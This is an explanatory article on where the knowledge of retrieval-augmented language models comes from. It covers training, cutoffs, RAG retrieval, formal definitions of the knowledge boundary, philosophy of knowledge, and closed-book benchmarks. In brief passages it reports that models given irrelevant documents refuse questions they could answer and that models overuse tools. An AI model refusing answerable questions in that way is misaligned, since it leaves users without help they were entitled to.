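# Knowledge boundaries of retrieval-augmented language models: what is in the weights and what is looked up

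## How a language model answers from memory and from retrieved documents

A retrieval-augmented language model is a language model paired with a search system. For each question, the search system fetches documents from a collection and places them in the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from that input. Most AI assistants in use today can answer this way, with the live web as the collection.

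A retrieval-augmented language model has two stores of facts. One is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other is a collection of documents. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights alone, with no documents in the input. Retrieved knowledge is what it can answer only because a document is in the input. The whole input, including the question and any documents, is called the context. The two stores fill up and go out of date in different ways, which makes it hard to draw a knowledge boundary, the line between the facts a system can state correctly and the facts it cannot.

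### How facts get into the weights

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, which they first cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training shifts the weights so that the token that in fact came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

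p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

Language models pick up factual associations as a by-product of learning to predict words, because a model will predict badly after "Dante was born in" unless its weights associate Dante with Florence. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models on sentences of this kind, counting a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it. The best performer was BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence rather than predict only the next one. On 305 questions that the researchers rewrote as blanks, the right word was among its top ten guesses 57.1 percent of the time, against 63.5 percent for a supervised system built for such tasks. Petroni and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand, and changing the wording sometimes improved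 or worsened the results, so they treat their scores as a lower bound on what the models know.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how facts enter the weights in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They tested each person's facts in wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not score well by repeating memorised sentences. The models learned in three phases. They first picked up general statistics, such as how often each birthplace occurs. Their scores then stalled at the level of an ideal model with no information about any individual, for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. They began to link names to attributes only after this stall.

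During the stall, the models were forming the circuit that recall depends on. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and an early one gathers the parts of a name at its last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act much like a database that maps the name to the person's attributes. A late attention layer selects the attribute that the sentence requires. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the stall, the stall disappeared. The models had 44 million parameters and were trained on artificial biographies, but earlier work had found that small models trained on such data store facts in a similar way to large ones.

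A model trained on a text cannot always state later what the text contained. Zucchet and colleagues describe training as lossy compression, and the losses depend heavily on how often a fact comes up. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could confirm a fact ("Is X the cure for Y?") before they could produce it ("What is the cure for Y?"). They then asked commercial models from OpenAI and Google about three topics from the years 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which many sources report; basketball scores, which fewer report; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about after the draw. The more coverage a topic had, the earlier the year from which the models could both confirm and produce the answers. For lottery numbers, they never fully managed both. Models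 can also lose facts during training, even ones that appear often. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, recorded a model losing 5.2 percent of facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages, while it learned 8 percent of those that appeared in ten or fewer.

The developer fixes the weights when training ends, and neither answering a question nor reading a document changes them. If a model reads about an election result in one conversation, it won't have that result in the next unless someone supplies it again. Developers can train the model further, but this is a poor way to add single facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new individuals quickly corrupted what the feed-forward layers stored about the old ones. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a fact in every training sentence, their models switched to stating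 the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), for example, describes a way to distil retrieved information into a separate parametric memory that works alongside the model. "Frozen" therefore describes one released version of a model, which a company may replace within months.

### The knowledge cutoff

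Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of the company's current models, so in December 2026 their weights contain little information about the preceding six months.

A language model's knowledge cutoff is blurry in practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page, distinguishes the date on which a model's training data ends from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates coincide for Fable 5.1 but are five months apart for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* puts that model's reliable knowledge cutoff at February 2025 and the end of its training data at July 2025. One likely reason for the gap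 is that a model needs to see information repeatedly to learn it reliably. When data collection stops in July, people have had five months to write about February's events but only days to write about July's.

A model's knowledge cutoff can also vary by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the safety and specification sheet for that model, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an exact date, April 30, 2026. Because models learn facts unevenly, that date can hardly mean that the model has full knowledge of events from the day before.

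### One question through a retrieval system

Retrieval gets around the cutoff by changing the model's input rather than its weights. The method takes its name from RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a system that Lewis, Perez and colleagues built at Facebook and described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). One of their test questions, "Who is the President of Peru?", illustrates the process.

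A retrieval system indexes its documents before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A document encoder, itself a small language model, then turned each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are near each other. The index stores these vectors in a form that allows fast search.

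When the question arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same kind. The retriever scores every passage z against the question x by the inner product of their vectors and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here d(z) is the passage vector and q(x) the question vector. The retriever keeps only the few highest-scoring passages, five or ten in RAG's training. The score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true or up to date. The retriever also sometimes misses the right articles. On a fact-checking dataset for which human annotators had marked the right Wikipedia articles, RAG's top passage came from one of those articles in 71 percent of cases, and at least one of its top ten passages did in 90 percent.

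The system then joins the passages to the question and hands the result to the generator, the language model proper. RAG used BART, a model with 400 million parameters. It paired the question with each passage separately, let the generator compute the probability of an answer y for each pair, and added up the results with the retriever's probabilities as weights:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

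Suppose there are only two passages, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the generator gives a name a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.5 given the second. Its overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A second version of RAG repeats this weighting for every token of the answer, so different passages can influence different words.

Later systems are often simpler. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the retriever picks five passages, and the system pastes them all into the context before the question, where the model reads them together. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this integration at the input. It also describes systems that feed retrieved material into the model's internal states or use it to correct the output probabilities at the end.

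Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document index can update a model's answers without changing its weights. They listed 82 posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, such as the presidency of Peru, and asked RAG who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from each date. RAG named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With mismatched indexes, it named only 4 percent of the 2018 leaders from the 2016 index and 12 percent of the 2016 leaders from the 2018 index. The source of that 12 percent is unclear, because articles from 2018 still mention former presidents and the generator may also have had some of the older names in its weights.

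### No switch between the two sources

In the designs above, the generator computes each token by running the context through its weights. The context and the weights both contribute to every token, so the model never chooses between looking something up and remembering it. It needs the weights to read the passage, and the same weights also hold whatever it learned about Peru in training.

Lewis and colleagues observed RAG combining retrieved text with memory when it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. As the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage that mentions the book had the most influence on the output. That influence faded after the first token of the title, as though any of the passages would now do. They then gave BART the opening "The Sun" with no documents, and it completed the title. The document had prompted the title, and the weights had supplied the rest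 of it.

A second result gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, whereas a system that can only copy answers from passages would score zero. Not all of these correct answers can be credited to the weights, because, as Lewis and colleagues note, a passage can contain strong clues to an answer without stating it. How much a model relies on each source also depends on its training. Atlas, a later retrieval model, was trained with passages of varying quality, and *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) links this to the model's tendency to fall back on parametric knowledge when the passages are poor.

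### Closed-book, open-book and searching

Researchers call it closed-book answering when a language model gets only the question, and open-book answering when it also gets documents or can use a search engine. Closed-book tests are still in routine use. Anthropic (2026) describes one for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, with questions on 41 subjects, in which the model may decline to answer instead of guessing. Compared with the previous Sonnet model, it gave more correct answers but also slightly more incorrect ones.

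The first RAG experiments compared answering from memory with answering from retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, working from memory alone, got 34.5 percent of answers exactly right. RAG got 44.5 percent with a generator less than a twentieth of that size. On WebQuestions, a version of T5 with extra training on names and dates scored 44.7 percent, against 45.5 for RAG. T5 and RAG are different models with different training, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to the documents alone.

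In its original form, RAG searches once with the user's exact question, takes a fixed number of passages and answers. This works for a question such as who the President of Peru is. It works less well for whether the President of Peru is older than the previous one, because a useful search for their ages needs their names first. Methods from 2023 made retrieval more flexible. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) mentions one in which the system decides when to retrieve as it writes, and another in which the model's draft answer shapes the next search.

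In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again, up to some limit. Whether a fact reaches the context then depends on whether the model searches and how it words the query, as well as on the collection and the retriever. Anthropic offers web search as a tool that an organisation can disable, so the same model may answer open-book in one organisation and closed-book in another.

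By 2017, question-answering programs were pairing a retriever with a "reader" that extracted the answer from the retrieved text. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues asked how far a language model could serve as a knowledge base by itself. Research in 2020 combined these approaches. Google's REALM trained a retriever and a language model together, starting in pretraining, while Facebook's RAG joined a retriever to a model that could write free text. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) paired an off-the-shelf search system with a language model without training them for the task. RETRO and Atlas followed in 2022. *Retro-li* (2024) notes that RETRO drew on many data sources, while RAG used a single copy of Wikipedia. RETRO also showed that a large external store could let a model match larger ones. Atlas did well on new tasks from only a few examples, and its operators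 could update its document store separately from the generator. Cheng and colleagues date the field's rapid growth to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, retrieval has expanded from fixed indexes to the live web, and assistants and agents now do the searching.

Suppose a retrieval-augmented assistant correctly names the President of Peru today. The model may have learned the name in training, before the cutoff. It may have found the name on a page published this morning, or an old page may have prompted it to complete the name from its weights, as with the Hemingway title. The user sees the same answer in all three cases and can't tell from it where the information came from or how old it is.

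## What a knowledge boundary is, and why retrieval makes it move

A language model's knowledge boundary depends on how the tester asks. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A usable definition of the boundary therefore has to state which wordings count and how reliably the model must answer correctly. For a system with retrieval, it also has to state which documents the model could reach.

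### A model without documents

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, define the boundary through probabilities. Take a fact k, and let Q_k be the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it. P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the answer a to the question q. The threshold ε must be greater than 0.5 and no greater than 1, so a model passes on a question only if the right answer is more likely than everything else it might say. Facts then fall into three classes:

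- Prompt-agnostic knowledge, which the model gets right in every wording: P(a | q) > ε for all (q, a) in Q_k.
- Unanswerable knowledge, which it gets right in no wording: P(a | q) < ε for all (q, a) in Q_k.
- Prompt-sensitive knowledge, which is everything else. The model gets these facts right in some wordings and wrong in others.

A fact is inside the boundary if at least one wording works.

Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a good one. It represents an ordinary question as vectors and adjusts them step by step to make the right answer more likely. A penalty keeps the meaning close to the original, and the program turns the vectors back into words whenever they come near enough to real ones. The researchers tested this on PARAREL, a set of facts that each come in several hand-written wordings. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's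 LLaMA 2 got 34 percent of the facts right with one randomly chosen wording, 55 percent when success with any hand-written wording counted, and 71 percent with the optimised wordings. The much smaller GPT-2 got 9, 18 and 48 percent.

A program that rewards the right answer might put that answer in the question. To check this, Yin and colleagues ran the same search on false facts. LLaMA 2 gave the false answer in 3.4 percent of cases, about as often as with the hand-written wordings, and never did so on a set of fake biological facts. But a model that has learned the true answer is hard to steer to a false one, so some of the 71 percent may still be guesses that the optimised wording made more likely. Asking the model to judge statements as true or false worked much worse. LLaMA 2 accepted 44 percent of the true facts and 36 percent of the false ones in at least one wording.

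*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates what a test shows from what the weights contain. It describes three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary encloses the facts that a model gets right in every wording the tester has tried, a limited set written Q̂_k. The parametric boundary encloses the facts that it gets right in at least one of all possible wordings, Q_k. The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as a question with an answer. Four types of knowledge follow:

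- Prompt-agnostic known: P(a | q) > ε for all (q, a) in Q̂_k.
- Prompt-sensitive known: P(a | q) > ε for some (q, a) in Q_k, but P(a | q) < ε for some (q, a) in Q̂_k.
- Model-specific unknown: P(a | q) < ε for all (q, a) in Q_k, although humans know the answer.
- Model-agnostic unknown: Q_k = ∅, because humans don't know the answer either.

The last type sits awkwardly in the scheme, since the survey takes its facts from human knowledge in the first place.

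Tests measure only the outward boundary, although people who ask what a model knows usually mean the parametric one. One successful wording shows that a fact is in the weights, but however many wordings fail, another might have worked. Petroni and colleagues faced this problem in 2019 and treated their scores as a lower bound.

Where the boundary falls depends as much on the threshold as on the wording. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measures a model's knowledge by its average score over 1,024 attempts at a problem without tools, and places the problem beyond the boundary only if that score is zero. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts is inside the boundary by this standard but far outside it by the standard of Yin and colleagues.

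Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use the spread of the model's probabilities instead. Their measure is entropy, summed over every word w in the vocabulary:

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Wang and Lu place questions with low-entropy responses inside the boundary. This method needs no answer key, so a program can explore the boundary by writing its own questions. Their definition requires answers to be both confident and accurate, but the entropy score measures only confidence, so a question about the current president would fall inside the boundary even if the model confidently named last year's.

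### Old versions in the weights

Outdated answers are common partly because a model's knowledge of a source can stop well before its stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They measure the match by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}) )

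A model's perplexity on a text is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words in that text. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month in which a model's average perplexity was lowest.

For three models trained on the Pile dataset, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. Another model, RedPajama, best matched Wikipedia versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers had removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

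Cheng and colleagues traced these mismatches to two causes. First, developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old text. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Second, developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate. One dataset still contained two documents that differed only in spacing. The Pile's developers had avoided the problem by including their dated Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a version of the Pile without these duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff.

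For *New York Times* articles, however, which accumulate over time and rarely change, the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one. The problem is therefore greatest for facts that get revised, such as who holds an office. A model may have been trained on text about the new president and still name the old one, because its training data contained more old versions of the article. Cheng and colleagues did not test this directly, since perplexity measures how well a model predicts a page, not whether it answers questions about it correctly. The models they tested date from around 2023, and developers may have improved their filters since.

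### Two sources, four cases

Once a model has documents, it can answer questions that its weights alone would get wrong. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, define the boundary of a retrieval system as the union of what the model can answer without documents and what the retrieved passages contain. M(q, ∅) is the model's answer with no documents, and R(q) is the set of passages that the retriever returns for q:

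KB_param = { q : M(q, ∅) is correct }

KB_ret = { q : at least one passage in R(q) contains the right answer }

KB_rag = KB_param ∪ KB_ret

The weights may or may not hold the answer, and the passages may or may not supply it, which gives four cases. Sun and colleagues sorted the test questions of three datasets this way. They asked each model for several answers without documents, and counted a question as known if the share of right ones exceeded a threshold. The retriever supplied three Wikipedia passages per question. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and the Google queries of Natural Questions, the counts were:

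| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hold the answer | 204 | 40 |
| Weights lack the answer | 2,125 | 1,241 |

By this definition, 2,369 questions were inside the system's boundary, nine in ten of them only because of the passages. When LLaMA 3, a newer model of similar size, was used with the same passages, the number of questions it could answer from its weights rose from 244 to 564. The weights mattered more on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 could answer 1,978 questions, about 18 percent of the total, for which the passages contained nothing useful.

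The four cases call for different behaviour. A system should use the passages when only they contain the answer and ignore them when only the weights do. When neither contains it, the system should respond "I don't know". Sun and colleagues trained their models to do this. In the last case they marked even a correct answer as undesirable, reasoning that rewarding it could make the model more likely to guess.

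However, a union overstates what the system can do. It includes every question whose answer appears in a passage, even if the model overlooks it. It also treats useless passages as harmless, but Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that models given only irrelevant documents tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly without them. Sun and colleagues' scoring separately measures how often a model uses a good passage and how often it withstands bad ones, but their formal boundary doesn't reflect either.

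### The boundary of the whole system

A definition that allows for these failures has to work with probabilities. The effective knowledge boundary is the line between the facts that the whole system gets right with a probability above ε and the facts that it doesn't. The system here means the weights, the document collection, the retriever and the rule for when to search. The formula below is a simplification for illustration and not an established result. It uses five quantities for a given question:

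- s is the chance that the system searches.
- r is the chance that the search results contain the answer.
- p₀ is the chance of a correct answer with no documents.
- p₁ is the chance of a correct answer when the documents contain it.
- p₂ is the chance of a correct answer when the system has searched and the documents lack it.

The system either answers from its weights or searches, and a search either finds the answer or misses it. Adding up the three paths gives:

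P(correct) = (1 − s)·p₀ + s·[ r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₂ ]

Consider an obscure fact that the model rarely recalls but can usually read off a page. Let p₀ = 0.10, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, and suppose that the system searches nine times in ten (s = 0.9) and finds the answer in eight searches out of ten (r = 0.8). Then:

P(correct) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

With ε at 0.5, or just above it as Yin and colleagues require, the fact is inside the boundary. If the operator changes the index and r falls to 0.3, the probability of a correct answer drops to about 0.28 and the fact is outside the boundary, although the weights have not changed. The fact crosses the boundary at r ≈ 0.58.

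Searching can slightly reduce accuracy on a famous fact. Let p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.97 and p₂ = 0.70, with s and r at their original values. The system is then right with a probability of about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the model alone, because a good page adds little to what the model already recalls and a bad page can cause a wrong answer. The fact stays inside the boundary despite this drop.

Whether a search is worth making follows from the same formula. Provided that p₁ is greater than p₂, searching raises the chance of a correct answer only if

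r > (p₀ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

To be worthwhile, the search needs to succeed about 6 percent of the time for the obscure fact and about 93 percent of the time for the famous one. All these inputs are invented, but researchers can measure p₀, p₁ and p₂ by comparing one model with and without documents.

The formula also treats s and r as independent of what the model knows, which is unrealistic for a search agent. Background knowledge helps an agent write good queries, so r probably rises with what the model knows. The chance of searching, s, should fall as knowledge rises, but it may not. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that models often misjudge what they know and use external tools for problems they could solve alone.

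### What makes it move

The most obvious way to move the boundary is to replace the document collection, which changes r. Lewis and colleagues showed this by swapping their Wikipedia indexes. Using a different retriever on the same documents also changes r, because it ranks them differently.

Time affects several parts of the formula at once. When Peru gets a new president, the right answer to a question about the office changes, and p₀ may fall from near one to near zero in a day because the weights still hold the old answer. r is also low until someone updates the pages and the search engine indexes them. After that, the system may answer correctly again, while the model alone still gets it wrong.

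The search policy sets s. For the obscure fact, with the original index, the system must search at least 63 percent of the time to keep the fact inside the boundary. If an organisation disables web search, the probability of a correct answer falls to p₀, or 0.10. Researchers have therefore begun to treat the decision to search as a boundary of its own. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) divides tasks into those that require a tool, those the model can do from its own knowledge, and those that combine the two. An agent that searches too little fails on tasks that require a tool, and one that searches too much wastes effort on tasks it could do without one.

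Training methods draw this line differently. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) runs a model on each question with and without tools, and uses the runs without tools to decide whether the question lies within the model's knowledge. *CoBRA* (2026) trains two versions of one model, one that answers without tools and one that must use them, and sorts questions by which version does better, with a third group for unclear cases. The comparison in *CoBRA* is closer to the formula, because a question can lie outside the model's knowledge and still not be worth a search if the collection has nothing on it.

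The user's wording affects p₀, as the PARAREL results show. It can also affect r, since a system that searches with the user's own words will find different pages for different phrasings. The wording may also affect whether a search agent searches at all.

Room in the context also matters, because a model can take in only so much text at once. In Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking test, a passage from a correct article was more often among the top ten retrieved than in first place. A system with space for ten passages thus has a higher r than a system with space for one, but the extra passages also give the model more irrelevant text to read, which may lower p₁. In a long search session, pages the agent has already read take up some of this space.

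### Whether looked-up facts count as known

So far, a system has counted as knowing whatever it answers correctly often enough. Philosophers usually require more, and Fierro and colleagues translate five of their definitions into conditions on language models. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but he counts something as a belief only if the believer also accepts whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. An older tradition, going back at least to Plato, adds that the belief must be justified. Linda Zagzebski requires it to arise from intellectual virtue, which for a model would mean that it came only from aiming at the truth. J. L. Austin treats knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions about related matters. Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and can't be broken down into belief plus something else. The nearest equivalent in a model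 would be a separate store of known facts, and Fierro and colleagues know of nobody who has found one.

The definitions can give different results for the same fact. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. These answers contradict one another, so the model fails Sartwell's test. It passes Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time and rarely leads to a wrong prediction. It also passes the justification test, because it correctly explained step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

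Experts also disagree about whether language models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54 percent said the language models of the time did not know anything and 11 percent said they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 percent saying the models had knowledge and 31 percent saying they did not. The definition based on intellectual virtue was popular in both groups.

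A fact the model has just read in a document is easier to justify than one it recalls. Fierro and colleagues count citations to sources among the possible justifications, and a retrieval system can point to the page it used. For a recalled fact, someone would have to trace the answer back to the training data or check the model's reasoning. Coherence is harder to achieve. A page can correct the model's answer to one question while the weights still supply old answers to related ones, so a system might name Peru's new president and then describe the predecessor's cabinet as the current one. For the virtue definition, Fierro and colleagues suggest that a tester should also show that the source is reliable and that the model drew its answer from the supplied text, for instance by examining its internal workings.

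Retrieval also produces versions of a puzzle about justification that the philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. In Fierro and colleagues' version, John mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from his view, so his belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. Similarly, an assistant might rely on an old page that names a minister who has since lost the post and regained it. An accuracy test would count the answer as a success, and the citation supports it, but the page was wrong for years and became right again by accident.

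In these cases, the model has already read the document. One can also ask whether the system knew a fact before it retrieved the page containing it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, consider a similar question about people. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and the notebook entry plays that role for Otto.

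They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook wrongly places the museum on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs. Likewise, in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, a model with the same weights gave different answers about who governs Peru depending on which of two indexes it used.

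Clark and Chalmers limit the argument to certain sources of information. They list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, its contents are easily available to him, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and the entries are there because he consciously endorsed them in the past. They consider it debatable whether the fourth is required. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for a user who was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

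A search tool meets some of these conditions better than others. A system that retrieves documents for every question consults its collection as constantly as Otto consults his notebook. A search agent that often answers from its weights is less constant, and Clark and Chalmers say that information counts less clearly as belief when a person often acts without checking it. Availability corresponds roughly to r. A small, well-indexed collection may make information easily available, while a search of the live web can take several queries and still not find the page. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to credit a person with a belief if retrieving it took a hard struggle "with mixed results".

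An assistant should not automatically endorse the web pages it finds, because anyone can write one. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it himself, so the better an assistant is at checking its sources, the less it resembles Otto. The assistant also fails the fourth condition, since it neither wrote nor approved the pages it searches. Notes that an agent had made and stored during earlier work would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

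Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the argument even for Otto. They accuse its defenders of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it is closely connected to the thinker. Neurons that control a muscle are connected to it without being part of it. They argue that showing a notebook belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own account requires states with non-derived content, meaning content that, unlike the meaning of a written word, does not depend on social convention. They add that brains, as far as the evidence shows, process information by different principles from notebooks and electronic devices. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms.

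The point about coupling means that connecting a model to an index doesn't by itself make the index part of what the model knows. The requirement of non-derived content is less useful for distinguishing the weights from the index. Web pages clearly don't meet it, but whether anything in a model's weights does is an open question. Adams and Aizawa also count personal computers among the devices that work differently from brains, so by their standard the weights may be no more cognitive than the documents.

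Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Clark and Chalmers argue that a brief disconnection doesn't matter as long as the information is there in most situations where he needs it. The same reasoning applies to an assistant whose search tool fails for a minute, but if its operator removes the tool permanently, the assistant can answer only from its weights.

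## Testing the same model with and without documents

Researchers measure what documents contribute by asking a model the same questions without documents (closed-book) and with them (open-book), then comparing the scores. In the formula above, the closed-book score estimates p₀. If the system searches for every question, the open-book score estimates r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₂.

Closed-book scores tend to understate how much information a model's weights hold. Comparing them with scores obtained with documents can therefore credit the documents for facts the model already had.

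### Why closed-book scores come out too low

One reason is that models differ in how willing they are to answer. The effect is visible in AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which a language-model agent wrote from academic and industry sources. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions, and each model gets one attempt at each, without tools.

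Accuracy on this test is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a second measure, the hallucination rate, over the remaining questions only:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

A rate of 59 percent therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59 percent of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined, not that 59 percent of all its answers were wrong. A net score combines the two measures by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

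| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |

These results are from autumn 2026, with Anthropic's two Claude models run at maximum effort and Google's two Gemini models at high effort. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the same row. Most of the rest appear in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a 59 percent hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy.

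Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and about 22 percent incorrectly, while Argon answered 48 percent correctly and about 2 percent incorrectly. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from how willing each model is to guess rather than from what it knows. A model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, and a model that declines whenever it is unsure gets no credit for facts it would have stated correctly if pressed. Argon's 48 percent therefore probably understates the knowledge in its weights by more than Fable 5.1's 68 percent does.

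Leading models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the scores, since the average net scores of 86 models on public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other.

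Marking answers too strictly or by the wrong criterion also makes tests underestimate what a model knows. Asked who owns the Paris Métro station Villiers, a model might answer "RATP Group" when the answer key has "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". A program that looks for an exact match rejects this answer. A program that accepts similar strings can reject it too and still accept the wrong answer "Paris", which resembles the key more closely. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on legal questions in which Mistral-7B's score rose from 7.8 to 60.1 percent once hand-written rules accepted valid variants.

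Writing such rules for every subject would take too long, so El Hamdani and colleagues restrict what the model can write. For each question, a program collects possible answers from a knowledge base, such as every entity it lists as the owner of something. The program stores their official names in a tree that branches token by token. The model writes its answer as usual, except that each new token must continue one of the names in the tree. A separator token lets it give several answers. This is still a closed-book test, despite the word "retrieval" in the method's name, because the model reads no documents and its weights stay the same.

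Questions with several right answers need a score that gives partial credit. If G is the set of answers the model gives and T is the set of right ones, then:

precision P = |G ∩ T| / |G|

recall R = |G ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the answer key lists four teams that Lionel Messi has played for, and the model names three of them plus the Spanish national team. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, but an exact-match test would score the answer 0.

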